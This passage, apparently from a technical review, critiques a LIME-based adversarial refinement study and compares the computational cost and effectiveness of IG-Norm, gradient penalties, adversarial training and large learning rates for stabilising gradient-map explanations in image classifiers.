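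The method flags a feature as spurious if its attribution is large but a reference network doesn't support it, if its input gradient is too large, or if its attribution varies too much between perturbed copies of the image. It then sets the flagged features to zero, penalises the network's gradients on them and adds FGSM examples to the training data. After retraining, it recomputes the attributions and repeats the process.

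Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.06% to 71.41% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100. But that budget is only about 2.6/255, a third of the usual one, and the paper does not give the number of PGD steps. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network kept 83.2% accuracy at 2/255 under a combination of four attacks. The budgets differ slightly, but these results don't suggest an advance on ordinary adversarial training.

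Wang, Nayyem and colleagues compare their network only with an undefended one. They don't report results for FGSM training without LIME, so they give no evidence that the explanations helped.

Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and weather effects, raise further doubts. With a budget of 0.03, the refined network averaged 82.45% accuracy under FGSM on these damaged images, but only 50.05% on the undamaged ones. On foggy images, accuracy under FGSM stayed near 57% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.03, while accuracy under PGD fell from 34.31% to 2.01%. This looks like catastrophic overfitting, a known risk of FGSM training. The paper doesn't use AutoAttack, which would be a better test.

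The paper also gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. The formula divides the margin between two classes by the size of the gradient, but omits the gradient on the flagged features because training has made it small. An attacker can still change those features, and the small effects add up. If 1,000 flagged values each have a gradient of 0.01, moving each by 0.03 changes the score by 0.3, which the formula ignores.

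## How do the training costs compare?

IG-Norm takes far more computation than adversarial training. On MNIST, its published settings imply 22 to 27 times as many passes through the network per batch. A gradient penalty takes fewer passes than multi-step adversarial training. In one recent comparison, raising the learning rate stabilised gradient maps about as well as a gradient penalty did, without any extra passes.

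### Counting IG-Norm's passes

Chen and colleagues say their method needs extensive computing power, and they trained on several GPUs in parallel. They don't give training times or the number of passes, but their settings allow an estimate.

On MNIST, adversarial training with 40 PGD steps takes 82 passes per batch. Each of its attack steps computes one gradient, whereas each IG-Norm attack step computes gradients at 10 points along the path and differentiates all of them.

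Computing the gradient at one point takes a forward and a backward pass, and double backpropagation through both adds two or three more, for a total of four or five passes per point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for a gradient penalty, which uses a single point, and their measured times fit that count.

IG-Norm's update then does the same at 50 points, so the total is

$$40\times 10+50=450\ \text{points}$$

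$$450\times 4=1{,}800\ \text{passes}\quad\text{to}\quad 450\times 5=2{,}250\ \text{passes}$$

Dividing by 82 gives 22 to 27. The loss on the clean image adds only two passes, but IG-Sum-Norm also needs the loss on the perturbed image at every attack step, which adds about 80 passes.

The same estimate for the other datasets gives similar ratios:

| Dataset | Attack steps | Path points, attack | Path points, update | Passes, IG-Norm | Passes, adversarial training | Ratio |
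|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 400 | 50 | 1,800–2,250 | 82 | 22–27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 200 | 50 | 1,000–1,250 | 42 | 24–30 |
| Traffic signs, flowers | 7 | 35 | 50 | 340–425 | 16 | 21–27 |

These figures are much lower than they could have been because the MNIST attack used fewer segments than the update. If both had used 50, each batch would have taken 8,200 to 10,250 passes, or 100 to 125 times as many as adversarial training.

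The gap with ordinary training is even wider over the whole run, because Chen and colleagues trained their undefended MNIST network for 25,000 updates and the others for 100,000. In total, ordinary training took about 50,000 passes, adversarial training 8.2 million, and IG-Norm 180 to 225 million.

### From passes to hours

The path points within one attack step don't depend on each other, so a GPU with enough spare capacity can process them at the same time. IG-Norm would then need only four to five sequential passes for each of the 40 attack steps and the update, or 164 to 205 in total, which is 2 to 2.5 times as many as adversarial training. In practice, IG-Norm should take between 2 and 27 times as long as adversarial training. The figure is probably nearer the bottom for a small MNIST network, which leaves much of a GPU idle, and nearer the top for a large network trained on photographs.

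Processing the points together uses more memory. With a batch of 50 images and 50 path points per image, the GPU has to hold the intermediate results for 2,500 images, along with a record of each backward run. PGD avoids this because it can discard each attack step's intermediate results before starting the next. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign, which also differentiates gradients, needed nearly 50% more memory than PGD training.

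A program could save memory by processing IG-Norm's path points one at a time, but this would add two passes per point. The penalty sums the gradients from all the points before taking absolute values, so the program would first have to run through every point to compute the sign of each attribution.

Pass counts predict training time well when both methods use attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that an epoch took almost twice as long with 10 PGD steps as with 5, which is close to the 1.8 ratio of their pass counts (22 and 12).

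Comparisons with ordinary training are less reliable. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a ResNet-50 at 19.25 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 123.85 seconds for adversarial training with 20 PGD steps. Adversarial training therefore took 6.4 times as long, although counting passes through the network would suggest 21 times.

Attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, which explains part of the difference. If computing those gradients takes about as long as a forward pass, an ordinary update takes three units of time and an attack step takes two. With 20 attack steps per update, the expected ratio is (20 × 2 + 3)/3, or about 14. The rest must have another cause. Much of the time in the ordinary epochs may have gone to work outside the network, such as loading images.

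### How long did IG-based training take?

Boopathy and colleagues timed IG-Norm and IG-Sum-Norm on a small MNIST network, using a 2.60 GHz Intel Xeon processor instead of a GPU. Both took at least four times as long per epoch as Int.

They used only 5 path segments. If that applied to both the attack and the update, each batch needed 40 × 5 + 5 = 205 path points, or 820 to 1,025 passes, which is 10 to 12.5 times as many as adversarial training. Int should take only about 84 passes, because its class activation maps come straight from the forward pass. By this count, IG-Norm should take 10 to 12 times as long as Int, which is consistent with "at least four" but well above it.

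Boopathy and colleagues did not test either IG method on a wide residual network because they considered the computation prohibitive. On CIFAR-10, at least, the limit was the computing power available to them. With 10 attack steps and 5 segments, IG-Norm would have needed 220 to 275 passes per batch there, whereas Chen and colleagues used 340 to 425 on traffic signs and flowers, with a residual network that had the same numbers of filters.

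Testing explanations can also take a lot of computation. Boopathy and colleagues looked for attacks that fool a classifier but barely change its explanations, and could not generate any within 200 hours for IG maps of the wide residual network on Restricted ImageNet. Chen and colleagues ran three 100-step attacks on each MNIST explanation. Each step differentiated an IG map, while a step of an ordinary PGD test needs only one gradient.

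### Seven ways to train for stable gradient maps

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared ordinary training with six ways of making gradient maps more stable. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on ImageNette. The six methods were:

- a smooth activation function, used from the start of training;
- a smooth activation function, swapped in after training;
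- a penalty on the squared 2-norm of the input gradient;
- one-step adversarial training;
- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against small perturbations of the weights instead of the input;
- a much larger learning rate, with no other change.

To measure sensitivity, they scaled each gradient map to length 1 and used a 10-step attack to move it as far as possible while discouraging changes in the network's output. If the attack turns the map through an angle α, the distance it moves is

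$$2\sin(\alpha/2)$$

A score of 0 means the map's direction didn't change, and 2 means it reversed. The ordinary ResNet-50's score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and a score of 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

| Training | Passes | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
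| Smooth activation from the start | 2 | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 2 | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| One-step adversarial training | 4 | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| SAM | 4 | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 2 | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Swapping the activation after training gave the ResNet-50 perfectly stable maps, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Among the networks that still worked well, the large learning rate and the gradient penalty gave the best combinations of accuracy and stability, but training with the penalty took about four times as long.

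### Why would a larger learning rate help?

A large learning rate prevents training from settling where the loss curves sharply. Suppose the loss along one weight w is hw²/2, so that its curvature is h. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to

$$w-\eta h w=(1-\eta h)\,w$$

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started, so training can settle only where h is below 2/η. For the ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers that limit from 400 to 4.

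This limit concerns the weights, whereas the stability of a gradient map depends on the input. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect on the later layers as some small change to those weights. If the output hardly responds to small changes in the weights, it can't respond much to small changes in the input either.

Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results of both kinds. Near the end of training, and on average, they give

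$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\;\le\;\frac{2}{\eta\,c}$$

Here λ_max(G_x) approximates the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, and c depends on the sizes of the network's weights and internal signals. Raising η lowers the limit as long as c doesn't fall.

A lower limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature, since the curvature might already have been far below the old limit. In experiments with a three-layer MNIST network, c rose with the learning rate near the end of training, and higher learning rates made the gradient maps more stable well before training finished.

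The argument applies to plain stochastic gradient descent. It may fail for optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight, such as Adam and AdamW. Chen and colleagues used Adam on MNIST, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AdamW for their transformers. The ViT-B/16 also became unstable when every layer had the same large learning rate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classifier.

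### How far can the comparison be trusted?

The large learning rate looks good partly because the alternatives used a very small one. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose 0.005 for the ResNet-50 so that every method would train without diverging. Practitioners often train residual networks at around 0.1, so they may already be getting much of the benefit. The experiment doesn't show how much a gradient penalty would add at a normal learning rate.

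The transformer baseline, an ordinary ViT-B/16, was also unusual because it used ReLU, whereas vision transformers normally use GELU. The network listed as having a smooth activation from the start used the standard GELU. Its sensitivity was 0.07, the same as with the large learning rate, but its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower.

Adversarial training used perturbation budgets of 0.0001 on the ResNet-50 and 0.001 on the transformer, which are more than 150 and 15 times smaller, respectively, than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). The results are therefore weak evidence of how much stability adversarial training provides at normal strength.

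The ranking also changed on CIFAR-10. With an 18-layer residual network, sensitivity was 0.35 after ordinary training, 0.24 with the large learning rate and 0.18 with one-step adversarial training. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57, making the maps less stable. For IG maps, the large learning rate was slightly worse than ordinary training (0.14 against 0.11), and adversarial training was better than both, at 0.07.

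Some explanations of transformers use attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. The large learning rate didn't reliably stabilise these explanations. For attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, it raised sensitivity on ImageNette from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes each patch's attention weights add up to 1. Larger learning rates concentrate the weights on fewer patches, so an attack can shift them further.

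Finally, the comparison includes no attacks on predictions. Stable map directions are weak evidence that predictions are robust, since Ivankay and colleagues' AAT networks had stable maps but almost no accuracy under PGD. A larger learning rate is therefore a promising way to stabilise gradient maps, but not yet a substitute for adversarial training.

### Is a gradient penalty cheaper than adversarial training?

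A gradient penalty takes about five passes, compared with four for one-step adversarial training, six for two PGD steps and eight for three.

This explains why the penalty was the slowest method in Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison but was faster than three-step PGD adversarial training in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments.

The two teams measured different slowdowns from a gradient penalty. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with the penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 2.5 times, as expected from the number of passes. Finlay and Oberman also measured 2.5 times on CIFAR-10, although they approximated the penalty with a finite difference. The higher figure may reflect less efficient code or different hardware, but neither of the first two teams tested this.

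### The cost of finding settings

IG-Norm also needs a lot of tuning, and Chen and colleagues had to do another training run for every penalty weight or number of segments they tried. By the same count as before, the ten trials of different segment numbers on MNIST took about ten times as many passes as training the final IG-Norm network. They ran similar searches on the other datasets.

On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues also used a much smaller learning rate for IG-Norm, starting at 0.000001, compared with 0.001 for adversarial training. If Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that small learning rates lead to sharper curvature, the smaller rate could have counteracted the IG-Norm penalty.

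Int also has a penalty weight to tune. In Boopathy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a perturbation budget of 6/255 in training, doubling the weight from 0.005 to 0.01 raised accuracy under attack by 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. On MNIST, accuracy under attack stopped improving at 0.01.

Raising the learning rate adds no new setting, since every training run needs a learning rate. But the benefit is greatest just below the rate at which training diverges, so finding the best value may take several failed runs.

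### Costs side by side

The table lists passes per update and measured training time. Times are multiples of ordinary training unless another baseline is given. The pass counts for gradient alignment, Int and IG-Norm are estimates. ART has no pass count because the available timing doesn't include the attack settings.

| Method | Passes | Measured time | What it protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 1 | Neither predictions nor explanations |
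| Large learning rate | 2 | About 1 (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | Gradient maps on ImageNette; predictions not tested |
| One-step adversarial training | 4 | About a quarter of 7-step PGD's time per epoch (Wong and colleagues) | Predictions, with a risk of sudden collapse |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues); about 4 (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | Predictions on ImageNet; gradient maps on ImageNette |
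| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 8 | 3.9 (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Predictions on ImageNet |
| Gradient alignment with a random neighbour | 8–10 | 4.1 (Joo and colleagues) | Gradient maps; predictions not tested |
| Adversarial training, 7 steps | 16 | 6.9 (Shafahi and colleagues) | Predictions, and explanations on small datasets |
| ART | – | 26 (Joo and colleagues) | Explanations on most datasets; predictions less than adversarial training |
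| Adversarial training on MNIST, 40 steps | 82 | Not reported | Predictions, and explanations to some extent |
| Int on MNIST, 40 steps | 84 | At most a quarter of IG-Norm's time (Boopathy and colleagues) | Predictions and class activation maps |
| IG-Norm on MNIST, 5 segments | 820–1,025 | At least 4 times Int's (Boopathy and colleagues) | Predictions at small budgets only |
| IG-Norm on MNIST, Chen and colleagues' settings | 1,800–2,250 | Not reported | Explanations; predictions less than adversarial training |
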